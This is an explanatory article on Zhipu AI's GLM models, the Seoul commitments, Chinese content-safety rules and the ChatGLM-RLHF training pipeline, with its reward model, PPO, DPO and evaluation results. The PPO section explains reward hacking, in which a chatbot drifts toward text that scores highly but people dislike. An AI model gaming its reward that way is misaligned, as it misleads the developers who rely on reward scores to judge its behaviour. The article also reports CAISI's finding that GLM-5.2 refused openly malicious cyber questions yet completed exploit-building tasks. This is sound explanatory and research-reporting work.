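# Zhipu AI's GLM reports and the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments

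## Zhipu, its GLM models and two meanings of AI safety

Zhipu AI is a Beijing company that develops large language models, the software behind chatbots and coding assistants. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded it in 2019, and it uses the name Z.ai abroad. Its models are called GLM, short for General Language Model. ChatGLM refers to both its early chat models and the product built on them.

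Zhipu listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange on 8 January 2026, becoming the first major Chinese AI developer to go public, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models. CAISI put the company's market value at about $7 billion at the listing and $65 billion by mid-July, and its 2025 revenue at $105 million. Caixin Global (2026) reported a net loss of 2.36 billion yuan for the first half of 2025, mainly from research and computing costs.

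In May 2024 Zhipu became the first Chinese company to sign the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge by AI developers to publish how they would handle severe risks from their most capable models. *ChatGLM* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2024), the company's account of its early models, rated GLM-4 close to OpenAI's GPT-4. Two years later Zhipu was months behind the leading American models. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable openly downloadable model at its release in June 2026, about level with an OpenAI model from the previous December. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Zhipu AI sparks new ‘DeepSeek moment’ with cost-effective coding model* that GLM-5.2 was the first Chinese model to reach the global top three on a major benchmark.

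### Releases since 2022

The table places the Seoul signature among the company's main releases. Zeng and colleagues give the dates up to June 2024, and the technical report *GLM-5* (2026) dates from February 2026. CAISI dates GLM-5.2, and eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) covers GLM-5.3. The dates for GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.4 come from *GLM-5.4* (2026), an entry on the software developer Simon Willison's weblog. In the right-hand column, an API is an interface through which other people's software sends requests to a model on the developer's servers.

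| Date | Release or event | What Zhipu made available |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | GLM-130B | The model and details of its pre-training |
| 14 March 2023 | ChatGLM | A public chat website, plus open weights for a small version |
| 16 January 2024 | GLM-4 | API and chat product |
| **May 2024** | **Zhipu signs the Seoul commitments** | |
| 5 June 2024 | GLM-4-9B | Open weights for a small version of GLM-4 |
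| 2025 | GLM-4.5 | Open weights, 355 billion parameters |
| February 2026 | GLM-5 | Open weights, 744 billion parameters |
| April 2026 | GLM-5.1 | Interim update |
| 16 June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Open weights |
| 14 August 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Announcement, with a two-week delay to the weights for safety evaluation |
| 23 November 2026 | GLM-5.4 | Access for coding subscribers; API from 2 December; weights planned |

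In *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出*, 吕 (2026) reported for the business outlet Yicai that Zhipu's management expected to launch a larger model, GLM-5.5, with about three trillion parameters, in December 2026.

Zhipu released GLM-5.4 in steps, citing safety. Subscribers to its coding service got the model at once, while the API was to open after a safety assessment, according to 罗's *智谱发布GLM-5.4，瞄准泛AI编程领域* (2026) in the Beijing News. The API opened nine days later, according to IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026). However, Willison found on the first day of the release that his own software could already access the model with a subscriber's key. Zhipu plans to release the weights after "necessary safety hardening". Neither 罗 nor Willison describes what the assessment or the hardening involves, and "safety" could refer to quite different work. The Chinese term, 安全 (ānquán), is broader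 still because it means both safety and security.

### How a developer trains a chatbot

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, used to predict the text that follows a given passage. Developers set these numbers in stages.

In the first stage, pre-training, the model predicts words that the training program has hidden in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, the program adjusts the weights slightly to improve later ones. For GLM-4, Zhipu used about ten trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) from web pages, Wikipedia, books, computer code and research papers. For GLM-5 it used 28.5 trillion, according to the model card for *GLM-5*. Much of what a model can do, including in chemistry and programming, starts to develop at this stage. Zhipu also filters out web pages with offensive language during pre-training, so it begins working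 on the model's behavior before the model can hold a conversation.

A pre-trained model continues text rather than answering questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches it to answer by training it to imitate good example answers to a set of prompts. Zhipu's developers wrote most of the examples for the first ChatGLM models, and the company later added material from outside suppliers. Zeng and colleagues found that prompts from real people mattered a great deal to the result, and that templates and machine-written answers were a poor substitute.

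Imitation has limits because recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) therefore has people judge several of the model's answers. The developer trains another model to predict these judgements, then uses the predictions to steer the chatbot towards answers people are likely to prefer. Zhipu asked its annotators to score answers on safety, factuality, relevance, helpfulness and human preference, so safety here means a quality that an annotator can see by reading the answer.

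After training a model, the developer decides how to release it. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can filter requests, close accounts and withdraw the model. If it publishes the weights instead, the model is said to have open weights. Anyone can then download, run and alter it, and the developer cannot take it back. Zhipu has published the weights for most of the models in the table. The choice affects which safety measures still work after release, because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals that the developer trained into the model.

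### Content safety and frontier risk

Content safety means keeping a model from producing offensive, illegal, biased or politically prohibited text. A chatbot that insults a user, for example, has failed at it. The harm is in the text itself, and the developer can find the failure by reading the conversation. Further training on better answers usually makes such failures less common.

Frontier risk is severe harm that a highly capable model could cause or enable, such as a major cyberattack, a biological weapon or a loss of human control. A model that can find a flaw in widely used software and write a working attack on it without help poses this risk, even if it is polite. The example is relevant to Zhipu, which wrote in the model card for *GLM-5.3* that cyber capability had "developed faster than we expected".

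Good results on content safety are weak evidence of low frontier risk, partly because the tests measure different things. Content tests check a sample of answers for prohibited material, while dangerous-capability tests check whether the model can complete a set task. Attack code need not contain any offensive words, and an annotator who scores answers for accuracy and helpfulness might rate it highly because it does exactly what the user asked.

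Training a model to refuse certain requests may also leave its ability to carry them out intact, and the change in its behaviour can be narrow. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 questions about cyberattacks, all of which had a plainly malicious or unauthorised purpose. It refused none of ten tasks that required it to build attacks on known software flaws, step by step and without the malicious framing. A blanket refusal of such tasks would be hard to justify, partly because security professionals do this kind of work legitimately. But a developer that looked only at the 30 questions would have underestimated how much its model could help an attacker.

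Tolerable failure rates also differ. A model that answers rudely one time in twenty is a poor product, but if it produces a working attack on a hospital network one time in twenty, an attacker can keep trying until it does.

The two areas overlap. Refusal training that stops a chatbot from writing hate speech can also stop it from answering an openly malicious question about hacking, and in GLM-5.2 it mostly did. This gives some protection against an unskilled person using a model on the developer's servers, but much less against someone who rephrases the request or downloads the weights and removes the refusals.

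### What Chinese rules require of a public chatbot

Zhipu already had legal duties on content before it signed the Seoul commitments. The main ones come from the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Seven agencies issued the Measures jointly, and they took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, including through an API. Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and exclude content that incites subversion or separatism, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or is violent, obscene or false and harmful. They must also take steps to prevent discrimination and respect privacy, reputation and intellectual property.

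If a provider discovers illegal content, it must stop and remove it, correct the model through further training, and report to the authorities. A service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must also undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator. Officials can order a provider to suspend a service if it refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious.

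The detailed requirements are in a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). It took effect on 1 November 2025 and builds on a technical document from February 2024, three months before the Seoul pledge. Standards of this class are recommendations. However, officials use this one to support filing and testing, so a company that wants to run a public chatbot has good reason to meet it. It sets out 31 risks:

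- eight concern content contrary to socialist core values, from subversion to pornography;
- nine concern discrimination;
- five concern commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property or disclosing trade secrets;
- seven concern the rights of other people, including health, reputation and privacy; and
- two concern inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

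The standard requires developers to reject a source of training data if more than 5% of the sampled content is illegal or "unhealthy". At least 90% of the model's sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. The standard recommends a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated monthly. A further 500 questions test whether the model refuses when it should, and another 500 test whether it refuses questions it should answer. This last set includes questions about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a chatbot cannot pass by avoiding every sensitive subject.

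Some of the 31 risks involve severe harm, including threats to national security, terrorism and danger to a person's health. But they are listed as kinds of prohibited content, and the test is whether a sampled answer contains them. None of the 31 is a capability, such as being able to break into a computer network without help, so a model could meet the 90% target and still be very good at hacking.

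The scope of the Measures has the same effect. They exempt companies and research institutions that develop or use a model without offering it to the public, although a model could be dangerous before anyone launches it as a service. They also contain no specific rule on publishing weights. For a developer such as Zhipu, the immediate commercial risk is that a chatbot gives a prohibited answer, which could delay a filing or lead to a suspension. It makes sense for the company to focus its annotators and test questions on that risk.

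Enforcement also concentrates on content. In the first phase of a 2026 clean-up campaign, the internet regulator acted against more than 14,000 AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the Chinese law firm 植德律师事务所.

Regulators still apply the Measures and do not appear to have amended them since 2023. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* records 48 new services that completed their filing in January and February 2026. China has also added other rules alongside the Measures. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026, and DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* describes its AI clause as a general statement that the government will strengthen risk monitoring and safety oversight. In March 2026 regulators issued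 measures on ethics reviews, which, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, require ethics committees for AI work that may pose ethical risks. Rules on human-like companion chatbots came into force in July. The state planning agency wants faster progress on a national AI law, which could change the current rules.

Chinese officials have considered frontier risk. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes a government-backed framework, in its second version since September 2025, that covers the spread of knowledge about nuclear and biochemical weapons and the possibility of AI self-awareness. The framework also proposes safeguards such as kill switches, but it is guidance and does not carry the force of the 2023 Measures.

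When Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments, it therefore had strong legal reasons to work on content safety but much weaker ones to tell the public about severe risks, which were the subject of the pledge. This raises the question of whether the pledge changed what the company published.

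## How the ChatGLM-RLHF pipeline works

*ChatGLM-RLHF* (Hou, Niu et al., 2024) describes how Zhipu trained its chatbot on human preferences. The paper came out in April 2024, a month before Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments. Hou, Niu and their colleagues all worked at Zhipu or Tsinghua University, so the paper is good evidence of what the company meant by safety before it signed.

The method follows the usual RLHF sequence of collecting human comparisons, training a reward model and then training the chatbot further. OpenAI described this sequence in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), its paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Most of Zhipu's additions address problems that arose when it applied the method to a working product.

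Zhipu used the pipeline on versions of ChatGLM with 6 billion and 32 billion parameters. Training the larger one with PPO, the main algorithm, took two or three days on at least eight to sixteen servers, each with eight high-end Nvidia chips. Zeng and colleagues list the pipeline among the techniques behind GLM-4 and write that human feedback helped with refusals, safety, answers that mixed two languages, and coherence in longer conversations.

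### Prompts and comparisons

Zhipu's developers started by collecting prompts that reflected real uses of a chatbot. They listed the purposes a prompt can have and made sure each had enough examples. A classifier then scored every prompt on whether its intention was clear, whether its meaning was clear, and whether a model could answer it.

A request to plan a three-day trip to Beijing on a budget of 5,000 passed the prompt filter. "The gentleman attended the meeting, dressed in formal attire" failed because it gives no hint of what the user wants. "Christmas, Reindeer, Christmas Tree" failed because it has no clear meaning, and a request for tomorrow's winning lottery number failed because no model can answer it. Simple rules also removed very short prompts. This filtering makes sense because an annotator who can't tell what the user wanted has little basis for preferring one answer to another.

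Each annotator read a prompt with two answers and chose the better one. Hou and colleagues say in their introduction that the answers came from the SFT model, but in their section on data they refer to various chat models and ways of sampling from them. Using various models and sampling methods would give the reward model a wider range of answers to learn from.

Zhipu had annotators compare pairs of answers to make their judgments more consistent. It then removed ties and cycles. In a cycle, annotators prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so no set of scores can reproduce their preferences.

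This left 221,866 comparisons. The average conversation had 2.4 turns, and the average answer was 268 tokens long. Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons for its chat model, more than six times as many, according to *Llama 2* (2023). Such comparisons are also noisy. OpenAI screened and trained its annotators and gave them detailed instructions, but they agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time.

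### What Zhipu meant by "safety"

Annotators had to consider helpfulness and safety. A helpful answer met every requirement of the prompt, gave accurate and valuable information, and was logically consistent. Bad grammar or an unexpected mixture of Chinese and English counted against an answer's helpfulness. A safe answer had no content that was harmful or toxic, or that could "potentially provoke controversy".

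This is a definition of content safety. "Harmful" is broad enough to include instructions for making a weapon, but Hou and colleagues don't give an example of severe harm or describe a dangerous-capability test. They also don't explain why the definition mentions controversy, though that part would suit a company that has to comply with Chinese content rules.

Annotators weighed helpfulness and safety together and recorded a single overall preference. Zhipu trained the reward model only on that preference, so the data don't show whether the preferred answer was safer or just more useful. Zhipu's published guidance doesn't specify which answer annotators should prefer when one complies expertly with a dangerous request and the other refuses.

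Meta collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and safety. *Llama 2* gives the example of detailed bomb-making instructions, which could be helpful but break the safety guidelines. Meta told the safety annotators to concentrate on adversarial prompts, which people write to draw out bad answers. It also recorded whether each answer was safe, and left out pairs in which the preferred answer was unsafe and the other was safe.

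Meta then trained two reward models. Its developers thought a single model might struggle to distinguish both adversarial prompts from ordinary ones and good answers from bad ones. Having two also let them measure accuracy on safety separately, which Zhipu couldn't do from its preference labels alone. But Meta's approach didn't test for frontier risk either.

OpenAI had already found this kind of judgement difficult. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that OpenAI first asked annotators whether an answer was potentially harmful, but stopped because this required too much speculation about how someone would use the answer. It then asked narrower questions, such as whether the text contained violent or sexual content. Those are easier to answer consistently but less directly related to severe harm, which often depends on what a user does after the conversation.

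### The reward model

Zhipu started the reward model from the SFT version of ChatGLM and trained it to produce a single number, r(x,y), for an answer y to a prompt x. In each comparison, y_w is the answer that the annotator preferred and y_l is the other one. The training program tries to reduce this loss:

loss = −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l))

Here log is the natural logarithm, and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The program subtracts one score from the other and uses σ to convert the difference into a predicted probability that people prefer y_w, and the loss increases as that probability falls.

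Suppose the preferred answer scores 2 and the other scores 1. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability is 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 73%, and the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. The table gives results for other gaps.

| Score gap | Predicted probability that people prefer y_w | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |

When the reward model ranks a pair of responses in the wrong order, the loss is large and the correction is strong. Once it scores the preferred response well above the other, widening the gap further barely reduces the loss.

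Zhipu's formula treats slight and strong preferences the same way. Meta asked its annotators how much better the chosen answer was, and required a larger gap between the two answers' scores when the preference was clear. *Llama 2* reports that this improved accuracy on helpfulness, especially for pairs with a clear difference in quality.

Another property of the formula caused Zhipu more trouble. Only the gap matters, so scores of 101 and 100 produce exactly the same loss as scores of 0.5 and −0.5. Nothing in the comparisons anchors the scores to a scale. Hou and colleagues found that the distribution of scores fluctuated a lot during training, and added a second term to the loss:

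r(x,y_w)² + r(x,y_l)²

The extra term, the sum of the two squared scores, is 20,201 for scores of 101 and 100 but only 0.5 for scores of 0.5 and −0.5, so training now favours scores near zero. Statistically, adding this term amounts to assuming in advance that scores follow a bell curve centred on zero.

As a side effect, the squared term penalises wide gaps between scores. Scores of 1.5 and −1.5, a gap of 3, give a term of 4.5, nine times the term for scores of 0.5 and −0.5, a gap of 1. If Zhipu gave the term too much weight, the reward model would tend to score answers too close together even when one was clearly better. Hou and colleagues don't publish the weight, so an outside developer would have to find a suitable one by experiment.

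### Correcting for length

People tend to prefer longer, well-structured answers, so a reward model trained on their choices can learn to favor length and give too little weight to content. To counter this, Zhipu balanced the data before training. Its developers grouped pairs of answers into buckets by the difference in their token counts. Within each bucket, they balanced the number of pairs in which the better answer was longer against the number in which it was shorter.

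In an invented example, a bucket holds 1,500 pairs whose answers differ by 41 to 60 tokens. Annotators preferred the longer answer in 900 pairs and the shorter in 600, so a reward model that always picked the longer answer would be right 60% of the time. If the developers drop 300 of the 900 pairs at random, the same rule is right only half the time, which is no better than guessing.

Balancing only the dataset as a whole could leave a length bias. If annotators chose the shorter answer in 70 of 100 pairs with a small length difference, and the longer answer in 70 of 100 pairs with a large difference, the longer answer would win exactly half the time overall. But a reward model could still learn that much longer answers usually win. Balancing within each bucket removes this pattern. Hou and colleagues say that narrower buckets work better, but they don't give the widths they used.

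Other research suggests that the technique has drawbacks. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) had tried nearly the same technique with bins of 10 tokens on three public datasets. They measured the correlation between scores and length, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

- On questions from WebGPT, a question-answering project, the correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.
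- On technical questions from Stack Exchange, the correlation fell from 0.55 to −0.09 and accuracy from 70% to 61.9%.
- On a set of conversations with machine-made preferences, the correlation hardly moved, from 0.67 to 0.62, and accuracy still fell, from 80% to 73.1%.

A reward model that relies on length can score well on data with the same bias, so lower accuracy isn't always a bad sign. In the Stack Exchange case, a chatbot trained with the balanced reward model gave much shorter answers. Simulated annotators preferred it to the ordinary version 57% of the time, but on the conversations they preferred the ordinary version.

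Some of the preference for length may also be genuine. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that a thorough explanation with evidence is naturally longer than a vague one, and that users sometimes ask for detail. If so, full balancing would discard some information about what people want. Hou and colleagues did not publish a comparison of their reward model with and without balancing, so it's hard to know how well the trade-off worked for ChatGLM.

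### Training the chatbot with PPO

With the reward model ready, Zhipu chose the prompts for training the chatbot itself. The chatbot generated several answers to each prompt, and the reward model scored them. If the scores varied too little, Zhipu dropped the prompt.

As an invented example, suppose four answers to one prompt score 2.1, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.0. The algorithm can learn almost nothing from them because they all look equally good. Scores of −1.0, 0.5, 2.0 and 3.0 are much more useful because they distinguish behaviour to encourage from behaviour to discourage. Hou and colleagues do not give the number of answers per prompt or the cut-off.

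The filter saves computing time, but low variance can mean that the answers are all good or all bad. If the chatbot reliably gave the same kind of harmful answer to a request, the filter could remove a prompt on which the chatbot needed correction. Hou and colleagues don't discuss this case, though more supervised examples or a wider search for different answers could deal with it.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) then trains the chatbot in repeated rounds. In each round, the chatbot writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and PPO changes the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The updated chatbot then answers the next batch. Another model, the critic, estimates what score to expect, and PPO compares each answer's score with that estimate. Zhipu ran about 600 to 800 rounds.

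PPO limits the size of each update. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) explains that the algorithm stops raising the probability of a good answer, or lowering that of a bad one, once an update has changed it by more than a set proportion.

Even small updates add up, and the reward model is only an approximation of human judgement. If the chatbot moves far from the answers on which the reward model learned, it may find text that scores highly and that people would dislike. Researchers call this reward hacking. The usual protection is a penalty for moving away from the SFT model:

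reward = r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x))

π(y|x) is the probability that the current chatbot gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y|x) is the probability under the SFT model. The number β sets the strength of the penalty, and Zhipu doesn't publish its value. Averaged over the chatbot's answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

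If training makes each token in a 250-token answer 1% more likely, the whole answer becomes 1.01²⁵⁰, or about 12, times as likely. The natural logarithm of 12 is about 2.5, so with a made-up β of 0.1, the penalty is 0.25. The answer is worth reinforcing only if the reward model scores it highly enough to offset that penalty.

### Comparing each answer with a stored one

The reward model's raw scores were also difficult to compare across prompts. ChatGLM had to do creative writing, mathematics, role-play and many other tasks, and typical scores differed widely between tasks and even within one task, so a score of 2 could be excellent for one prompt and poor for another.

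Wu and colleagues had shown why this can happen. Annotators only ever compare answers to the same prompt. Add any number δ(x) that depends on the prompt to the scores of both answers, and it cancels out:

[r(x,y_w) + δ(x)] − [r(x,y_l) + δ(x)] = r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)

The main loss doesn't depend on the offset δ(x), and human comparisons contain no information about it. But δ(x) does affect PPO's updates, because the critic must learn the typical score for each prompt and is often wrong while learning. Two reward models that agree on every pair of responses can therefore produce different results under PPO. Zhipu's squared-score term discourages large offsets, but Hou and colleagues still found large differences in scores between prompts.

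Their solution was a reference reward. Before PPO begins, Zhipu generates one answer to each prompt and stores it as y_ref. During training, it subtracts that answer's score:

reward = [r(x,y) − r(x,y_ref)] − β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x))

In a hypothetical example that ignores the KL penalty, a new answer to one prompt scores 4.0 and the stored answer scores 3.8, a gain of 0.2. A new answer to a second prompt scores −1.0 and the stored answer scores −2.0, a gain of 1.0. The first new answer has a much higher raw score, but the second receives five times as much credit under the reference reward because it improves more on the chatbot's earlier answer.

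Scoring each new answer relative to a stored one suits Zhipu's reward model, which was trained on comparisons. At the start of training, both answers come from almost the same model, so the average reward is close to zero and training is steadier. Zhipu found that it then didn't need the usual steps for rescaling rewards.

However, the method subtracts the same number from the score of every answer to a prompt, so it doesn't change how the answers rank. If the reward model scores a fluent but incorrect answer above a correct one, the incorrect answer will still score higher after the subtraction.

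Relying on one stored answer also involves some luck. If that answer is unusually bad, nearly every later answer to the same prompt will look like an improvement. Shen, Zhang and colleagues published a similar method in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards* in March 2024, a month before Zhipu's paper. They generated several baseline answers and subtracted the average score, which should make a single odd answer matter less.

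They tested this on a model with seven billion parameters. On prompts about harmlessness, it won 32% of comparisons against ordinary PPO, lost 15% and tied the rest, with people judging the cases that GPT-4 could not settle. They also analysed a simplified case in which every answer is either good or bad. In that case, the average signal shrinks as the reward model becomes less reliable, so prompts on which the reward model is often wrong have less influence. If the reward model passed 10% of bad answers and failed 20% of good ones, the signal would fall to 70% of its full size.

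Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) later used relative scores in *Does RLHF Scale?*, a study of training at larger scale, but calculated them differently. They generated several new answers to each prompt, subtracted the group's average score from each answer's score, and divided the result by the spread of the group's scores. Several of them worked at Zhipu, so the company's researchers had moved beyond a single stored reference by the end of 2024.

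*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) recommends passing centred scores through a sigmoid, which limits the reward any answer can receive. The gains of 0.2 and 1.0 above would become 0.55 and 0.73. This limit reduces the incentive to seek extreme scores, where a flawed reward model is probably least reliable.

### Capability forgetting

After training on preferences, ChatGLM lost some abilities that it had learned from supervised examples. When asked who it was, the SFT model replied that it was ChatGLM, but the version after RLHF called itself "an AI assistant". The later version also produced invalid JSON. JSON is a strict format that lets one program read another's output, so even a missing bracket can stop the receiving program from working.

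Hou and colleagues call this capability forgetting. They suggest it happened because the prompts in the two stages differed and the reward model missed such fine details. The KL penalty evidently didn't prevent it, probably in part because the penalty covers an entire answer, and a broken bracket may involve only one token among hundreds. The penalty also applies only to prompts in the PPO training set, few of which may have involved JSON.

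Zhipu therefore mixed some supervised learning back into PPO. At each step, the chatbot trained on its own scored answers and also on a small set of prompts with answers written or checked by people. For the second group, the program used the same objective as in supervised fine-tuning:

extra loss = −log π(y|x), added up over the human-annotated examples

This loss is high when the chatbot gives the correct next token a low probability. If the correct token is "ChatGLM" and the chatbot gives it a probability of 90%, the loss is about 0.1. If the probability falls to 10%, the loss rises to 2.3, and the update pushes the chatbot back towards the original answer. Training uses the reward model to improve general quality and the examples to preserve specific details.

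OpenAI had used a similar remedy. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that when PPO made InstructGPT worse on some public language tests, OpenAI's researchers mixed in more training on ordinary pre-training text. Zhipu's examples were more targeted, since they came from particular tasks that the company wanted to protect. But developers have to know which abilities are at risk, and any ability they overlook could still deteriorate without anyone noticing before release.

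The same process could in principle weaken refusals that a model learned during supervised fine-tuning. Zhipu's two examples are about identity and formatting, and Hou and colleagues don't report testing whether refusals persisted.

### Zhipu's version of DPO

PPO is slow because the chatbot must keep writing new answers during training. Generation took up more than 80% of the training time and complicated how Zhipu divided the work between chips. Developers often place different layers of a large model on different chips. This works well for training on finished text, but a chatbot writes one token at a time, and each token must pass through every layer before the next can begin, so many chips sit idle. For PPO, Zhipu instead divided the calculations within each layer between chips and ran copies of the model on different batches.

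Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) avoids the problem by using answers that already exist. In its original form, it needs no reward model. The program takes a better and a worse answer to the same prompt and minimises:

loss = −log σ(β log[π(y_w|x)/π₀(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π₀(y_l|x)])

This is the reward model's loss with a different score. An answer's score is now β times the logarithm of the ratio between its current probability and its probability under π₀, the model after supervised fine-tuning. When training starts, these probabilities are equal, so both answers score zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one. With an invented β of 0.1, the gap between their scores becomes 0.14 and the loss falls to about 0.63. The chatbot learns the preference directly, and the comparison with π₀ discourages it from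 drifting too far from that model.

Zhipu changed how it obtained the pairs. It still trained a reward model and used it to score answers, then paired answers whose scores differed. Annotators therefore didn't have to compare every pair used to train the chatbot. Once it had the reward model, Zhipu could generate new answers and turn them into training pairs at little extra cost.

However, the accuracy of the labels in those pairs depends on the reward model, and the best version agreed with people on just 65% of test comparisons. Mistaken labels come from people in the original method, but in Zhipu's version a systematic fault in the reward model, such as a preference for style over accuracy, can spread through as many pairs as the developers create. Selecting pairs with clearly different scores probably helps, because reward models tend to be more accurate when one answer is much better,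 but it also selects the cases where a systematic bias is strongest.

Hou and colleagues considered an even simpler method, rejection sampling, in which the chatbot writes several answers and trains on the highest-scoring one. Meta used this method for its first four rounds of human-feedback training before adding PPO, according to *Llama 2*. DPO uses more of the data because it also learns from the worse answer. But rejection sampling and DPO both train on answers prepared in advance, so neither corrects mistakes that first appear during that round of training. Hou and colleagues expected PPO to do better in general because it can correct those mistakes, and in their tests it did slightly better than DPO.

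Human preferences later became a smaller part of Zhipu's training. By *GLM-4.5* (2025), the company was putting more weight on tasks whose results software can check, such as programming. In *GLM-5*, a general stage of human-style alignment follows separate training in reasoning and independent work.

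## What the ChatGLM-RLHF experiments found

Hou and colleagues used two tests to find out whether preference training had improved ChatGLM. GPT-4 graded the models' answers on a benchmark, and people chose between answers from two versions of the larger model. ChatGLM improved on both tests, but much more on some tasks than on others. Hou and colleagues also measured how often the reward model's judgments matched people's.

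### Grades from GPT-4

The benchmark, *AlignBench*, has 683 Chinese questions in eight categories, from mathematics to role-play. Liu, Lei and colleagues (2023), several of whom also worked on the ChatGLM-RLHF paper, collected questions from an online chat service and from researchers, then discarded the easier half. GPT-4 compares each answer with a human-checked reference answer and scores it from 1 to 10, with the reference counting as an 8. Mathematics and logic account for 30% of the questions but half of the overall score.

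| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 billion parameters (6B) | 4.58 | 4.80 | 4.90 |
| 32 billion parameters (32B) | 6.37 | 6.68 | 6.75 |

PPO raised the 6B model's score by 0.32 points and the 32B model's by 0.38. These gains are small compared with the 1.79-point gap between the two SFT models. The Chinese developer DeepSeek got a similar gain from DPO, which raised its 67B chat model's score from 6.43 to 6.69.

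Hou and colleagues don't give margins of error, which Miller (2024) recommends for tests like this one in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. As a rough guide, if the difference between two versions' scores had a standard deviation of 2 points across questions, the margin of error on the overall difference would be about 0.17. Under that assumption, the gains over SFT are probably real, but PPO's lead of 0.07 over DPO at 32B could easily be due to chance.

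GPT-4 is also an imperfect judge. Liu and colleagues found that it ranked pairs of answers in the same order as people did 75% of the time, excluding ties. Agreement was lower for writing (70%) and open-ended questions (68%). GPT-4's average scores for eight models matched people's almost perfectly, but those models ranged from a small Llama model to GPT-4 itself, so that result is little evidence that GPT-4 can reliably judge differences of 0.3 points.

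GPT-4 has a known bias towards longer answers. The 32B model's answers averaged 306 tokens after SFT, 380 after PPO and 411 after DPO, and Hou and colleagues accept that the added length may explain part of the improvement in creative writing.

ChatGLM-RLHF reports that average length increased by 22.9% for PPO and 32.6% for DPO, but its token counts give 24.2% and 34.5%. Both reported percentages would fit an SFT average of about 309 tokens, so Zhipu may have updated that average without recalculating the percentages.

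PPO shortened the 6B model's answers from 255 tokens to 237, although "ChatGLM-RLHF" states that every model gave longer answers after preference training. This mistake works against Zhipu, because the 6B model's score rose by 0.32 while its answers got shorter, so GPT-4's bias towards longer answers is unlikely to explain that gain.

### Choices by people

For the human comparison, Hou and colleagues used 400 Chinese prompts, 50 in each of eight areas. Two annotators compared the 32B model's answers to each prompt after SFT and after PPO. Zhipu told them to be generous with ties so that a win would mean a clear advantage.

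PPO won 30% of the comparisons (about 120 prompts), tied 55% and lost 15% (about 60 prompts). The "on average 15% more wins" in the paper's abstract is the difference between wins and losses in percentage points. In relative terms, PPO won twice as often as it lost.

The sampling error can be estimated by counting a win as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1. The average is then 0.15 and the variance is 0.30 + 0.15 − 0.15², or about 0.43. The standard deviation is 0.65, and dividing it by the square root of 400 gives a standard error of 0.033. A 95% margin is about twice that, so PPO's true advantage on prompts like these is probably between 9 and 21 points. With only 50 prompts in an area, the margin grows to between 14 and 21 points. The ranges below use the same calculation.

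| Area | PPO won | Tied | SFT won | Difference in points | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 40% | 52% | 8% | +32 | 15 to 49 |
| Role-play | 42% | 42% | 16% | +26 | 6 to 46 |
| Knowledge | 36% | 50% | 14% | +22 | 3 to 41 |
| Programming | 22% | 72% | 6% | +16 | 2 to 30 |
| Semantic extraction | 30% | 50% | 20% | +10 | −9 to 29 |
| Multilingual | 32% | 44% | 24% | +8 | −13 to 29 |
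| Logic | 20% | 64% | 16% | +4 | −13 to 21 |
| Mathematics | 16% | 70% | 14% | +2 | −13 to 17 |
| **All areas** | **30%** | **55%** | **15%** | **+15** | **9 to 21** |

The results for mathematics and logic are compatible with no improvement, a moderate improvement or some decline. In mathematics, PPO won on eight prompts and lost on seven. The contrast with creative writing is better supported, with a gap of 30 points and a margin of error of about 23. But it compares the best of eight areas with the worst, which tends to exaggerate the difference.

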